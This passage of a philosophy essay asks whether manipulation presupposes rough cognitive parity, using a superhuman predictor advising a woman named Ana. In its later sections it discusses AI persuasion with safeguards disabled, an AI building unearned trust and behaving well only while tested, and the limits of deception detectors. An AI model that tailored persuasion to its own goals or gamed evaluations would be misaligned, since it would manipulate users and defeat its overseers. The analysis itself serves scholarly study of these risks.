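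Mixed accounts challenge premise 2 in the same way as Klenk's definition, because there can be an explanation of why the predictor mentioned Clara no matter how far its abilities exceed Ana's.

### Noggle's Mistake Account

In a 2025 book, Noggle defends what he calls the Mistake Account, on which manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. He wants to explain why people call both trickery and pressure manipulation. The mistake can be a faulty mental state, as in trickery, or an akratic choice (one made against one's own better judgment), as in pressure.

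The message about Clara could produce a mistake of either kind. If Ana forgets her father, she is paying too much attention to something less relevant. If she remembers him, judges that she ought to stay, and takes the job anyway because she can't bear to lose to Clara again, her choice is akratic. The fact about her work produces neither mistake when it is a good reason and she gives it the weight it deserves.

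Whether the Mistake Account is target-centred depends on whose standards determine what counts as a mistake. For akratic choices, the standards must be the target's own, because a choice is akratic only if it conflicts with the chooser's judgment. For faulty mental states, the choice of standards is more open to dispute. In 1996 Noggle used the influencer's standards, while Hanna uses objective ones. Noggle's summary of the new account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't settle which standards apply. If the influencer's standards count, a predictor that sincerely considered Clara more important than a sick father would not be manipulating Ana by drawing her attention from the father to Clara. It would be manipulating her if the standards are objective or Ana's own.

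Noggle and Shlomo Cohen have debated the account in the Journal of Practical Ethics. One question is whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia, and Noggle grants in the encyclopedia that this claim may not be convincing. For example, parents who buy their teenager a phone because a quiet week is worth more to them than the money have given in to nagging, but it isn't clear that they have acted against their better judgment.

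### Which reasons count

Anyone who defines manipulation as interference with a person's responses to her reasons has to say which reasons count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists objective, subjective, moral and prudential reasons among the candidates, and argues that these definitions are hard to evaluate until their defenders choose. In the story of Ana and Clara, the choice makes little difference as long as Ana's own values, morality and the facts about her father all favour staying, but it matters when they diverge. Suppose her father is about to recover completely, and only the predictor knows. Ana then has little objective reason to stay, so the message about Clara distracts her from nothing objectively important, even though it distracts her from what matters most in her life, judged by what she believes and cares about.

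Another problem with an objective standard is that a superhuman predictor might sometimes be the only one able to tell whether it was manipulating Ana, because it may know much more than anyone else about medicine, careers and whatever else bears on the decision. There would still be a right answer, but Ana and her family couldn't find it.

People who rely on an objective standard may also infer manipulation from any choice they think foolish. In *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller called a range of sales practices manipulative. According to the encyclopedia entry, Sarah Skwire replied that they seemed to be reasoning backwards from purchases they considered irrational, and that this showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves.

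Using the target's own standards avoids this problem but creates another, because manipulation can shape those standards. A woman whose husband has gaslit her for years may believe that she has excellent reason to leave every decision to him. By her present standards, she responds well to her reasons when she obeys. Renzo's 2021 analysis sets aside a related kind of case. It covers misleading someone about what her values require, but not implanting new values, as when a militia brainwashes a child soldier into thinking that members of a minority have no moral worth. A predictor that spent two years making Ana care less about her father would therefore fall outside the analysis. Reminding her of him afterwards would not reveal the damage, because she would no longer mind.

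A person's reasons may sometimes be indeterminate. For example, the values of Armstrong's ageing billionaire may not have favoured any one charity over the others.

A defender of the parity argument can fairly reply that a predictor could search for targets and topics where such gaps exist. But husbands, militias and valets can exploit the same gaps with ordinary human abilities, so the gaps don't show that the concept presupposes that persuader and target are rough equals. The gaps also don't change the verdict on the Clara message when she has a settled view about her father and the facts support it.

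Dowding and Oprea, in *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024), complain that many philosophical accounts ignore how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. If a message were manipulative whenever it left its target short of that ideal, almost every message would be manipulative, because nobody weighs every reason correctly. So it seems better to compare Ana's reasoning with how she would have reasoned without the message. Hanna's phrase "for the worse" suggests such a comparison.

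But suppose Ana was already so preoccupied with the salary that she would have forgotten her father anyway. Mentioning Clara then makes Ana's reasoning no worse, although the predictor is using the same trick. One could instead compare her reasoning with what it would have been if the predictor had sent her the most relevant facts. But then advisers would count as manipulating people whenever they gave less than the best possible help.

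### Nonrational influence that helps

A graphic picture of what smoking does to people may give a smoker no new information and still not manipulate him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses cases like this against definitions on which any nonrational influence on a decision is manipulation. It also mentions using the Golden Rule to get people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end of what they plan to do. Noggle calls some influence of this kind "non-rational counselling". Barnhill quotes him as saying that you don't manipulate someone by vividly describing starving children so that she will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight.

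Target-centred accounts can explain these cases if they count influence as manipulation only if it makes the target worse at responding to her reasons. A predictor could send Ana a photograph of her father because it forecast that she would otherwise forget him. The photograph might affect her feelings more strongly than the sentence about Clara did, but it would help her choose according to what she cares about.

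This explanation depends on a view about how much weight things deserve, which people disagree about. Barnhill, for example, takes the argument over whether a sad film is manipulative to be about whether it makes its audience sadder than they should be. If appeals to emotion are manipulative only when the emotion is inappropriate, people who disagree about which emotions are appropriate will also disagree about which appeals are manipulative. They would have the same disagreement whether the persuader was a human film director or a superhuman predictor.

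Someone might still defend the message about Clara by saying that any message draws attention to one thing and away from others, so the predictor was bound to influence Ana in some nonrational way. The encyclopedia entry has a reply to a similar defence of nudges. A man on a crowded train can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door to make him late for their job interview.

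### Identical reasoning and identical verdicts

The original message to Ana, with the fact about her work, raises a more serious problem. In that story, her father's health gives her no reason to stay, and she gives the fact the weight it deserves whichever of the three advisers sends it. Only the searching predictor, however, chose the fact because it would make her accept. If whether Ana is manipulated depends only on her reasoning, the verdict must be the same for all three advisers. The friend clearly doesn't manipulate her, so on these accounts the searching predictor doesn't either.

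Renzo discusses a case with a similar structure. Al dislikes Clint, so he gives Bianca overwhelming but misleading evidence that Clint is about to detonate a bomb that will kill many innocent people. In a second version, Al has been careful and believes what he tells her, but he is mistaken. In a third, nobody tells Bianca anything, but an optical illusion gives her equally convincing evidence. Each time, she reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill Clint. In the first two versions, she can't tell whether Al is lying or mistaken.

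Renzo asks why it should matter where her evidence came from, and he accepts that she is equally responsible for her decision in all three versions. But he thinks Al's lie affects whether someone may harm her to save Clint, because Al's liability to be harmed can wholly or partly displace hers.

Odd lighting can create an optical illusion that leads Bianca into the same error as Al's lie, but lighting doesn't manipulate anyone. A purely target-centred account therefore needs some addition, even when the target reasons from false evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, in discussing Noggle's account, that people often experience manipulation as a violation, and hardly anyone would feel violated by an optical illusion. Renzo's definition requires an intention to make the target fall short, so he can distinguish Al's lie from both the illusion and the honest mistake.

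That condition doesn't distinguish Ana's advisers in the same way. The searching predictor intends her to accept the job, but it needn't intend her to respond badly to her reasons, and she doesn't respond badly to them. So it isn't manipulating her by Renzo's definition. It isn't by Hanna's either, since Ana's deliberation gets no worse, or by the Mistake Account, since she makes no mistake. Gorin can distinguish the searching predictor from the friend, but only by how the predictor chose its message, which makes no difference to Ana's reasoning.

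None of this saves premise 2, which says that nothing else in the concept yields a verdict when the markers fail. "Not manipulation" is a verdict, and some philosophers may be content with it. They could say that a person who has correctly weighed a true and relevant fact has no grounds to complain about who gave it to her or why.

But the same verdict would apply to a great deal of influence. Many decisions are close, with good reasons on both sides. Suppose Ana faces 100 such decisions over ten years. Each time, the searching predictor decides what it wants her to do and finds a true and relevant reason that will make her do it. She reasons well every time, and every time she does what the predictor wanted. With only a friend to advise her, she might have done what the friend hoped on 50 or 60 of them. If manipulation depends solely on the target's reasoning, the predictor has never manipulated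 her. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has to identify a difference between the predictor and the friend that lies outside Ana's reasoning.

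## Whether it matters that the influencer could have produced any other belief

Ana reads the same sentence about her work, and weighs it in the same way, whether her friend or the searching predictor sends it. But if the predictor had been trying to keep her at home, it would have searched its million messages and found one that made her stay, which her friend could not have done.

This complaint mixes two points. The predictor could have brought about either choice, and the merits of the job made no difference, since Ana would have accepted it whether or not it suited her. An influencer can have the power to bring about either choice without making the merits irrelevant.

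### What a conviction is worth as evidence

Suppose someone argues to Ana for 200 claims, of which 100 are true, and she starts out 50% confident in each. If his method convinces her of 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, she ends up believing 80 truths and 20 falsehoods. So she should be 80% confident in a claim he convinces her of, and only 20% confident in one he doesn't.

Now suppose the method convinces her of 95% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones, so she ends up believing 95 truths and 95 falsehoods. This method convinces her of more truths than the other one did, but being convinced of a claim is no evidence that it is true, so she should still be 50% confident in it.

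In general, Ana should multiply the odds she gave a claim beforehand by this ratio:

P(she ends up convinced, if the claim is true) / P(she ends up convinced, if the claim is false)

The ratio is 4 for the 80/20 method and 1 for the 95/95 method. If she had thought a claim 10% likely (odds of 1 to 9), the 80/20 method should bring her to about 31% (odds of 4 to 9). A method tracks the truth to the extent that its ratio is above 1.

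*Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, concludes from this that refusing to believe a persuasive argument is the correct response for anyone who knows that false arguments sound just as convincing to them as true ones. Faced with a persuasive case for a radically new account of the early Bronze Age, the blogger would agree that it made complete sense and still refuse to believe it.

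The test assumes that Ana has nothing to go on except her own conviction. If she can phone the team abroad and ask what they work on, she has evidence that doesn't depend on how persuasive the message was. (If she knew the 95/95 figures and reasoned perfectly, the method would stop moving her, but few people discount their own convictions so thoroughly.)

The test also explains why effectiveness alone is a poor sign of brainwashing. Effective persuasion is suspicious when it would have worked as well for a falsehood. The proof that there is no largest prime number is convincing, but nobody can write an equally convincing proof that there is one.

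Armstrong came close to this in the discussion of *Hacking humans*, when Dagon asked him under what conditions it would be bad for an AI to change people's minds. He answered that if an AI can convince any human of any belief under some condition, the condition isn't enough to constrain the AI's power, and the process is unlikely to track the truth. For example, the AI might be allowed only quiet, rational chats. If such chats could lead people to any belief, the fact that a belief came from one would be very little evidence that it is true.

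### Ability and policy

Armstrong was right to write only "unlikely". Nearly all of a newsreader's listeners would believe any football score she read out, but their beliefs about football scores are still very reliable because she reads out the real ones. Similarly, a predictor that could instil any belief might instil only true ones.

An influencer's ability is the range of beliefs and choices it could bring about, while its policy is the rule by which it decides what to send in each situation. Suppose two predictors each succeed in 95% of their attempts to convince Ana of something. A truthful predictor tries only when the claim is true, so she never ends up believing a falsehood because of it. An indifferent predictor tries whenever it would like her to believe the claim, whether or not it is true. The two have the same ability, but Ana's conviction is excellent evidence for the claim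 if the truthful predictor produced it and no evidence if the indifferent one did.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with the language model GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. A version with its safeguards disabled raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, so the direction of the change depended largely on the policy the model was given. The results are average changes in belief, not rates of conviction, so they don't translate directly into the 95/95 case. But a participant who didn't know which instruction the model had received would have had little reason to trust the change in her own mind.

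If the relevant difference between the searching predictor and Ana's friend is their policy, people who think the predictor manipulates Ana have to give up a purely target-centred account, but they don't have to accept the parity argument. A predictor far beyond human ability could have the friend's policy, and Ana's cousin, who has ordinary abilities, could have the searching predictor's policy but fail more often. Premise 2 would then be false, because we could use the influencer's policy to decide whether the influence is manipulative when the markers don't settle it. Gorin and Klenk already define manipulation partly by the influencer's policy, since they ask whether the influence would have been different if it had not tracked or revealed the target's reasons.

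Whether influence is manipulative doesn't depend only on whether the influencer's policy tracks the truth. A sincere astrologer convinces clients of true and false predictions alike, but she isn't manipulating them. A predictor that used subliminal images to instill only true beliefs would track the truth, yet subliminal influence is a standard example of manipulation.

It also matters whether the influencer's policy tracks the truth of each statement or the truth of the belief it produces. In the story of Ana's 100 close decisions, the predictor gives her a true and relevant fact each time, so she can rely on those facts, but not on her resulting belief that the job, the flat or the holiday is the right choice. The predictor would have led her to that belief whether or not it was true. Similarly, if the newsreader read out only real scores but left out every match her own team lost, her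 listeners would know the right score for each match she reported but have a badly mistaken view of the season.

In a close decision there may be no right answer to track. A policy that respected Ana's reasons would then leave the outcome to her, perhaps by giving her the best considerations on each side. The searching predictor's policy never leaves the outcome to her, however evenly balanced her reasons are.

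### Two people with the same mental history

Philosophers of free will have long argued about a similar question, whether a manipulator's presence can affect someone's moral responsibility when her mind is the same as it would have been without him. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) reviews the main answers.

One of their cases comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Carl has promised himself to eat no snacks for six months. He has a few moderate urges to snack every day, all of which he could resist, and he sometimes gives in. A manipulator then flashes subliminal messages at him, which produce about one extra urge a day. Carl gives in to about 5% of these, or roughly nine snacks over the six months. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for those snacks depends on whether the urges arose normally or came from the manipulator.

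That seems right about responsibility. But if subliminal messages count as manipulation, the manipulator did manipulate Carl, whereas nobody manipulated him when he was simply hungry. So the source of an urge can determine whether someone has been manipulated, even if it doesn't affect how much we should blame them.

On bypassing views, roughly, people aren't responsible for an action if it comes from attitudes that changed significantly in a way that bypassed their capacities for control over their mental lives. It doesn't matter who or what changed them. In one of Mele's cases, psychologists replace the values of a kind woman called Sally while she sleeps, and she wakes up and murders her neighbour. In a variant, a freak electromagnetic storm does the same to a woman called Natalie. Bypassing views excuse both women for the same reason. De Marco defends this approach in *Manipulation, machine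 induction, and bypassing* against the objection that cases without a manipulator count in favour of rival views.

Bypassing views have more trouble with another of Mele's cases, which resembles Ana's more closely. In a universe where earlier causes determine everything, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She creates a zygote that she knows will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Bernie is exactly like Ernie and does the same thing, but his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Nothing ever bypassed Ernie's control over his mind. Many people still think he is less responsible than Bernie, and the only difference between the two men is that Diana created Ernie's zygote for the result it would have. The searching predictor similarly chose Ana's message for its result.

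Manipulator-focused views try to explain why that matters. Gideon Yaffe argues that a manipulator tracks his victim. If she strayed from the way he wants her to respond to reasons, he would put her back on course, so "fewer lives are available" to her than under blind causes, which would let her stray. The searching predictor fits this description well, because it would have tried another message if the fact about Ana's work had not moved her.

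However, De Marco and Cyr point out that the same is true in Harry Frankfurt's famous cases. A neuroscientist secretly monitors Frank's brain and will make him choose a certain option if he isn't going to choose it himself. Frank chooses it on his own, so the neuroscientist never intervenes. Fewer lives are available to Frank too, but most people still hold him responsible. Marcela Herdova's list of what makes one person another's tool faces a related difficulty. It includes the condition that the victim would have acted differently if the manipulator had wanted her to. Frank also meets this condition, which is close to the complaint that the predictor could have produced any other belief in Ana.

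An influencer's unused power therefore seems to be the wrong thing to object to. Suppose a patient predictor sends Ana the reason it thinks best, and would search for something more effective only if she refused. She accepts immediately. Like the neuroscientist, the predictor was determined to get its way but never had to act on that determination, and it sent what the friend would have sent, for the same reason. It is hard to see how it manipulated her, although it would have done so if she had refused. An objectionable policy makes an influence manipulative only if it explains the message the target actually received.

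Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias take the source of an action to be the cause that best predicts it across many changes in circumstances. Diana's decision is a better predictor of Ernie's action than his own decision is, because she has allowed for everything that might distract him, so they conclude that the source of his action lies in her. By the same reasoning, the source of Ana's choice may lie in the searching predictor, because she would have gone abroad even if the work there had been dull, but would have stayed if the predictor had wanted her to.

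This account makes the manipulator's ability matter again. De Marco and Cyr suggest that its verdict on Carl might depend on whether the extra urge was all his manipulator could do or just the minimum needed. They object that a novice neurosurgeon might try to turn a sweet-natured woman into a killer and succeed by luck. His decision would be a poor predictor of what she would do, so the account would place the source of the murder in her, although she seems no more responsible than Sally. The objection also applies to manipulation, since a clumsy liar who fools one person in 50 has manipulated that person, however little control he had over the result.

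De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing view of responsibility has to accept something counterintuitive. For manipulation, the choice between the two families of views is more constrained. Neither a storm nor an optical illusion can manipulate anyone, so an account of manipulation has to include some fact about the influencer. The Frankfurt and neurosurgeon cases suggest that this fact isn't how much the influencer was able to do.

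### What Ana can find out

If the verdict depends on policy, Ana may be unable to reach it from the message alone, because the truthful and the indifferent predictor may send her the same one. Suppose she finds herself convinced of a claim that she had thought 50% likely. If she thinks the two predictors are equally likely, she should be about 67% confident in the claim. If she is 90% sure that the predictor is truthful, she should be about 91% confident, and if she is sure that it is indifferent, she should stay at 50%. Thinking harder about the message won't help, since the indifferent predictor would have chosen one that still convinces her after she has thought it through.

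A test that doesn't mention the influencer's policy would therefore be convenient. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes that an AI's statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think. He wants a standard that doesn't require anyone to attribute beliefs or intentions to an AI, or to decide what is really good for people, and that uses conditions researchers could at least approximate with real people. But whoever sets up those conditions can influence the result. Ana can't read everything relevant to a career at once, so somebody has to decide what she reads first, who summarises the rest, and when she has had enough time. A predictor that made those decisions might get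 her to endorse either choice. If neutral people made them instead, and her answer still changed with the order of reading, there would be no single answer to compare her actual choice with. And when her answer is stable, the test can't distinguish the friend from the searching predictor, because they sent her the same words.

Between people of similar ability, the problem is much less serious. Suppose a friend will argue for anything that suits him. False claims are harder to argue for, and he isn't especially good at it, so he convinces Ana of 60% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. She should then be 67% confident when he convinces her, even if she knows that he doesn't care about the truth. Because his ability is limited, the fact that he convinced her is still some evidence for the claim, whatever his policy is. That protection shrinks as the influencer improves, and it is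 gone when he can convince her of 95% of true claims and 95% of false ones. Tarsney makes a related point about social norms. He thinks people can tolerate mild deception from each other because their rough parity limits what anyone can gain by it. For example, it is much easier to take someone's life savings with outright lies than with carefully selected truths.

So cognitive parity matters, but not in the way the parity argument needs. Parity lets people learn something from being persuaded without first finding out what the persuader is trying to do. Without parity, there may still be a fact about whether the predictor is manipulating Ana, but she may be unable to discover it.

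She could try questioning the predictor. Tarsney discusses a suggestion by Owain Evans and colleagues that users could ask an AI questions such as whether they would change their minds after researching the matter for a day. He replies that a sufficiently capable AI might discourage people from asking the right questions, for instance by building unearned trust, or might find answers that mislead without being plainly false. She could also check the predictor's record, but a predictor that expected this could give her honest advice for years and use its influence only on the decision it aimed to change.

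Someone other than the target may be better placed to check whether an AI's advice depends on the facts. Testers could rerun the advice with the facts changed, which nobody can do with a friend's advice. They might give the AI 1,000 simulated clients whom a job would suit and 1,000 whom it wouldn't, and see whether it persuades both groups to accept equally often. Tarsney suggests a similar test, in which a monitoring system puts an AI through thousands of invented scenarios, with its memory erased after each one, to see whether it takes advantage of gullible or corruptible people. He distinguishes this from answering misleading statements, where he thinks the honest side has a natural advantage because it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would accept on reflection than away from it. The honest side has no such advantage in detecting which systems are inclined to mislead,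 so testers would have to create one by knowing far more about the AI than it knows about them.

A predictor that recognised the tests could behave well until they were over. Some researchers hope to avoid this with detectors that identify strategic deception using more than the AI's behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet establish how reliable such detectors are, because researchers lack the necessary examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

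For now, Ana could treat every predictor as the blogger treats new theories of the Bronze Age, and refuse to let it change her mind. This would protect her from the indifferent predictor, but she would also learn nothing from the truthful one.

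## Manipulation between people of unequal knowledge and power

A three-year-old and a patient deciding about an operation both depend on people who know far more than they do, so neither can protect themselves by refusing to let anyone change their mind. Premise 3 of the parity argument is that method markers work only if the influencer can't foresee how the target will respond to each message and choose messages accordingly. Parents, doctors and advertisers can do both to some extent. If the premise is true, it should already be hard to tell when they are manipulating someone.

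### Parents and small children

A parent is ahead of a small child in every component of cognitive parity. He knows more about almost everything, he can often tell that she is about to cry before she can, and he can think of many ways to get her to put on her coat. In an example from Cohen, a little girl refuses to change out of her pyjamas, so her parent tells her that dressing faster than he does will show that she is "truly a grown up". Cohen lists this among the manipulations of an ordinary morning.

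The gap between parent and child doesn't make this verdict difficult. The parent knows that dressing quickly doesn't make anyone a grown-up, and he gives the child this bad reason because he expects it to work. The case is unusual because hardly anyone would object to it.

People would object to a divorced father who tells his daughter every Friday how lonely he will be if she spends the weekend with her mother, until she no longer wants to go. His advantage over her is no greater than the other parent's over the girl in pyjamas, but his tactic has more effect on his daughter's future. In a few years, the girl in pyjamas will dress herself because school starts at nine. The father's daughter is learning that his feelings should decide whom she sees, and she may still believe that as an adult.

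Parents have to steer children who can't yet judge the reasons for what they are doing. But part of the aim of raising a child is that she will eventually judge such reasons, and her parents' steering, for herself. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan considers the suggestion that manipulation is justified only when its target would endorse the method as well as the result. A grown woman may well laugh about the pyjamas. She probably won't laugh about the weekends, unless her father was so successful that she still sees nothing wrong with them, in which case her approval would do little to justify what he did.

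At the other extreme, rocking a newborn to sleep is not manipulation, because he has no reasoning to interfere with. So the concept of manipulation requires the target to be somewhat responsive to reasons, as a three-year-old is, but not to have a capacity close to the influencer's.

A parent's advantage over a toddler is also temporary, unlike a superhuman predictor's advantage over Ana. Parents can justify steering a toddler as a way of helping the child learn to judge for herself. The predictor couldn't justify steering Ana that way, because she can already judge for herself.

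### Doctors

Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. He knows much more about medicine than the patient does, but he relies on his authority and the patient's wish to stay on good terms with him, not on that knowledge. A landlord with no special knowledge could get a tenant to accept a higher rent in the same way. The doctor and patient can both see the pressure, so the case is fairly easy to classify, and it wouldn't become harder if the doctor knew ten times as much about the drug.

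The surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate is a harder case. She isn't hiding anything, since the patient can work out one figure from the other, but she is relying on how people generally respond to wording. If 75 out of 100 patients would agree to surgery after hearing the survival rate and only 60 after hearing the fatality rate, the wording changes the decision of at least 15 of them, but she can't tell which 15. A superhuman predictor could identify them and choose the wording for each patient separately.

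Philosophers disagree about whether the surgeon is manipulating her patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that they have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Some defenders of nudges say that a doctor has to present the odds some way, and that even if she gives both figures, one has to come first.

The same disagreement would arise if the surgeon's patient were another surgeon who knew the operation as well as she did, so it doesn't seem to be the kind of indeterminacy that the parity argument predicts. Her colleague might be more likely to think of the other figure, which would make the tactic less effective but wouldn't settle whether it was manipulative.

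### Advertisers

An advertiser's main advantage is that it can test which messages work. A company may know less about a person than her sister does, but it can try 20 versions of an advertisement on thousands of people.

In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". He compared its target to a man beset by demons that give him a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. In 1982 the philosopher Robert Arrington argued that advertising very seldom manipulates people or undermines their autonomy. Five years later Roger Crisp argued that it can be manipulative when it works by means other than information. Michael Phillips concluded from a large body of empirical evidence that some advertising is manipulative, but that critics greatly overestimate its power.

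If Phillips is right, Galbraith was wrong about how much advertising resembles a demon. But they disagree only about the facts, and both can accept that an advertiser who really could instil a passion for chamber pots would be manipulating people. Galbraith used a demon with superhuman powers to make the charge of manipulation clearer, which would be a strange choice if the concept applied only between rough equals.

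However, the demons don't give their victim reasons, so they are more like Albert with his horror-film slides than like the searching predictor, which sends Ana a true and relevant fact. The debate about advertising is less helpful with messages like the one Ana receives, since most of it concerns advertisements that don't inform people.

### Con artists

A con artist may know less than his victim about almost everything. His advantage is narrow, usually a story he has told many times and a good sense of who will believe it. He can deceive a judge or a professor of economics who is at least as intelligent as he is.

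*Games Criminals Play* (Allen and Bosta, 1981) describes how prisoners manipulate prison staff through a series of subtle steps. Corrections1, a trade publication for prison staff, summarises the sequence as selection, setup and play. A prisoner picks an officer who seems empathetic, overworked or fair, and builds rapport through light conversation, compliments and small favours. Then he gets the officer to bend a minor rule, which gives them a shared secret. Someone who checked each step on its own might find nothing wrong before the rule was bent, but the sequence as a whole is clearly manipulative because of the plan behind it.

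Con artists mostly look for people who will believe their story. If one person in 500 would believe it, a con artist who tells it to 5,000 people can expect to find about ten victims. A predictor can instead search 5,000 stories for one that a particular person would believe. Both methods match a story to a person who will believe it, and nobody thinks the con artist is less manipulative because he chose his victims for their credulity.

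But selecting people isn't always objectionable. If a charity writes one honest leaflet and mails it only to people who are likely to give, few would call that manipulation. The charity sends everyone the same message, whereas the searching predictor tailors its message to Ana so that she will accept. This difference supports the part of premise 3 about selecting the message, but it doesn't show that there is no verdict when an influencer selects the message.

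### When the weaker party manipulates

Weaker parties often manipulate stronger ones. Cohen points out that children manipulate their parents to get their way, patients manipulate doctors to get prescriptions, and workers manipulate employers to get benefits. In one of Barnhill's examples, a couple are discussing whether to go camping when the partner who wants to go calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the other partner gives in to avoid disappointing them. The first partner has made it much harder to say no, but nothing in the example suggests that either partner is cleverer or more powerful than the other.

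Prisoners have very little power over the people who guard them. In *Professional Nurses' Experiences Regarding Antiretroviral Adherence by Incarcerated Individuals*, an interview study with prison nurses, one nurse describes prisoners with HIV who ask for a special diet. If the nurse tells them they don't qualify under the body mass index rule, they go back to their cells and stop taking their medicine because they want the food. The nurses call this manipulation. The prisoner has no control over the rule, but he knows that the nurse is responsible for his health, so he can put pressure on her by damaging it.

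The more powerful side can also misuse the word "manipulation". According to *A systematic review and mixed-methods synthesis of the experiences, perceptions and attitudes* of prison staff towards self-harm, staff often divide self-harm into "genuine" and "non-genuine", and count "manipulation" as non-genuine. They often regard prisoners whose self-harm they see as non-genuine as less deserving of care, and some staff in England and Wales reported that they resisted starting the process for assessing and managing these prisoners' risk. But someone can injure himself to get a response and still be in great distress, so even if staff are right to call his method manipulative, that doesn't settle what he needs.

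These cases show that the concept doesn't require parity in power. They show less about cognitive parity, because a prisoner who watches the same officers all day may understand them better than they understand him. A better example is a five-year-old who cries in a shop to get sweets. Her mother is ahead of her in every respect and knows exactly what the girl is doing, but can still be manipulated into buying them. So a target can be far superior cognitively to the influencer. This example doesn't test Premise 3, which is about influencers who are superior to their targets.

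### What a relationship allows

Greenspan gives a reason why people judge the same tactic so differently in different relationships. She thinks manipulation is wrong, when it is wrong, because the manipulator has set unfair terms of social exchange, which she compares to price-fixing. People constantly adjust to each other's moods, approval and requests, so everyone has some power over other people's choices, and a manipulator takes more than a fair share of that power.

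The terms of a relationship can permit some manipulation. A teacher who hides her doubts about her subject to get beginners interested, or a friend who cheers someone up by steering the conversation towards the good parts of his life, is doing what people expect in that role. Greenspan also describes "compensatory" manipulation, which makes up for terms that were already unfair. An employee whose boss would reject any idea of hers may have a good excuse for letting him think it was his own.

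Such permissions have limits. Greenspan imagines that Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't follow the sirens, and that the crew then uses the opportunity to mutiny. The crew uses the power he gave them for a purpose other than the one he intended. Being the weaker party doesn't always excuse manipulation either. Greenspan mentions "the tyranny of the weak", as when someone uses tears to make another person's refusal look unsympathetic.

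She also describes a boss who presents every unpleasant task as a favour, on the grounds that he could have assigned something worse. One of her students reported a variant in which employees had to talk as if they had volunteered. The employees may fully understand what is happening, but the arrangement keeps them from discussing it openly, which makes it harder to challenge.

Greenspan's proposal mainly addresses the evaluation question. She says she is trying to identify what is wrong with manipulation when it is wrong, not to state the conditions for it. Unfairness alone doesn't make an act manipulative, because an employer who openly offers desperate people a terrible contract treats them unfairly without manipulating them.

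Her view is still a problem for the parity argument. Suppose Ana hired the searching predictor as a careers adviser to help her work out what matters to her. It broke those terms by picking an answer and finding the sentence that would make her give it. If it works as a recruiter for the company abroad, she knows that its job is to get her to accept, and the same message is a less serious breach or perhaps none. But even a recruiter would have an unfair share of the power if it could nearly always get the answer it was meant to get. On this view, a larger gap strengthens the complaint without making it less clear. Ana can also complain before she knows how the job will turn out, contrary to premise 5, on which only outcomes are left to judge.

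Greenspan adds that targets have some power, because a manipulator needs their trust to keep manipulating them and they can withdraw it. Her boss can expect suspicion and some eye-rolling. Ana would find it much harder to punish a predictor in this way if it could forecast when she would stop trusting it.

### What people say in surveys

If people think manipulation requires rough cognitive equals, their judgments about whether someone was manipulated should change when they learn that the influencer is far more capable than the target.

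The psychologist Magda Osman (2023), in *Free will*, describes a series of studies that asked people where in daily life others use psychological tactics to manipulate them without their awareness. In *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, 961 people of 46 nationalities each described an experience of their own. Marketing was the most common setting, named by 45%, while 11% named research, 11% the media, 3% politics and 2% therapy. Respondents thought they had kept some free choice even when someone had manipulated them.

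Where people suspect manipulation depends on how researchers ask. *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* reports three studies with 222, 377 and 283 participants. People who considered the matter in general most often suspected manipulation in research and therapy, while those who thought about their own experiences most often suspected it in media and marketing. Therapists and advertisers both know things about the mind that most people don't, but they also differ in their aims and methods, so these surveys can't show which difference people were responding to.

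People also suspect manipulation where there is none. *Lay Theories of Manipulation* (Khon, Johnson and Hang, 2020) reports five studies in which consumers with a strong drive to make sense of their surroundings were more likely to make this mistake. A belief that advertisers are very powerful may therefore reflect the believer's own psychology as much as the advertisers' actual power.

In the voting study by Niker and colleagues, ratings of manipulativeness fell nearly as much when the influencer shared the respondent's outlook as when he gave reasons. The researchers suggest that people give like-minded others privileged access to their decisions. That fits Greenspan's view that a relationship can license influence, though sharing an outlook with someone is much less than giving him permission.

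*The honesty behind tears* studied crying, a tactic often open to the weaker party. Participants rated people about 0.4 standard deviations more manipulative when the situation suggested manipulation. Tears raised the average rating by 0.45 points in those situations and by only 0.18 points in the others, so they counted more against people who seemed to have a motive for crying.

Finkel and Krämer (2022), in *The robotic mentalist*, came closest to testing the influencer's cognitive ability. They had 200 people, mostly students at a German university, talk to a humanoid robot that recommended gift vouchers. They varied how well the robot seemed to understand other minds, at three levels, and whether the company behind it seemed to have a manipulative intent. They expected people to find the robot least credible when it seemed able to read minds and the company seemed manipulative, but they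 found no significant differences in credibility. However, each group had only 33 or 34 people, too few to detect a small effect, and they asked participants about the robot's credibility, not about whether it was manipulating anyone.

None of these studies isolates cognitive ability. Researchers could do so by giving people a story in which the persuader is Ana's friend, the foreseeing predictor or the searching predictor, and asking whether Ana was manipulated. The message and the result would be the same in every story. If people judged the friend and the foreseeing predictor differently, that would suggest that they care about foresight itself.

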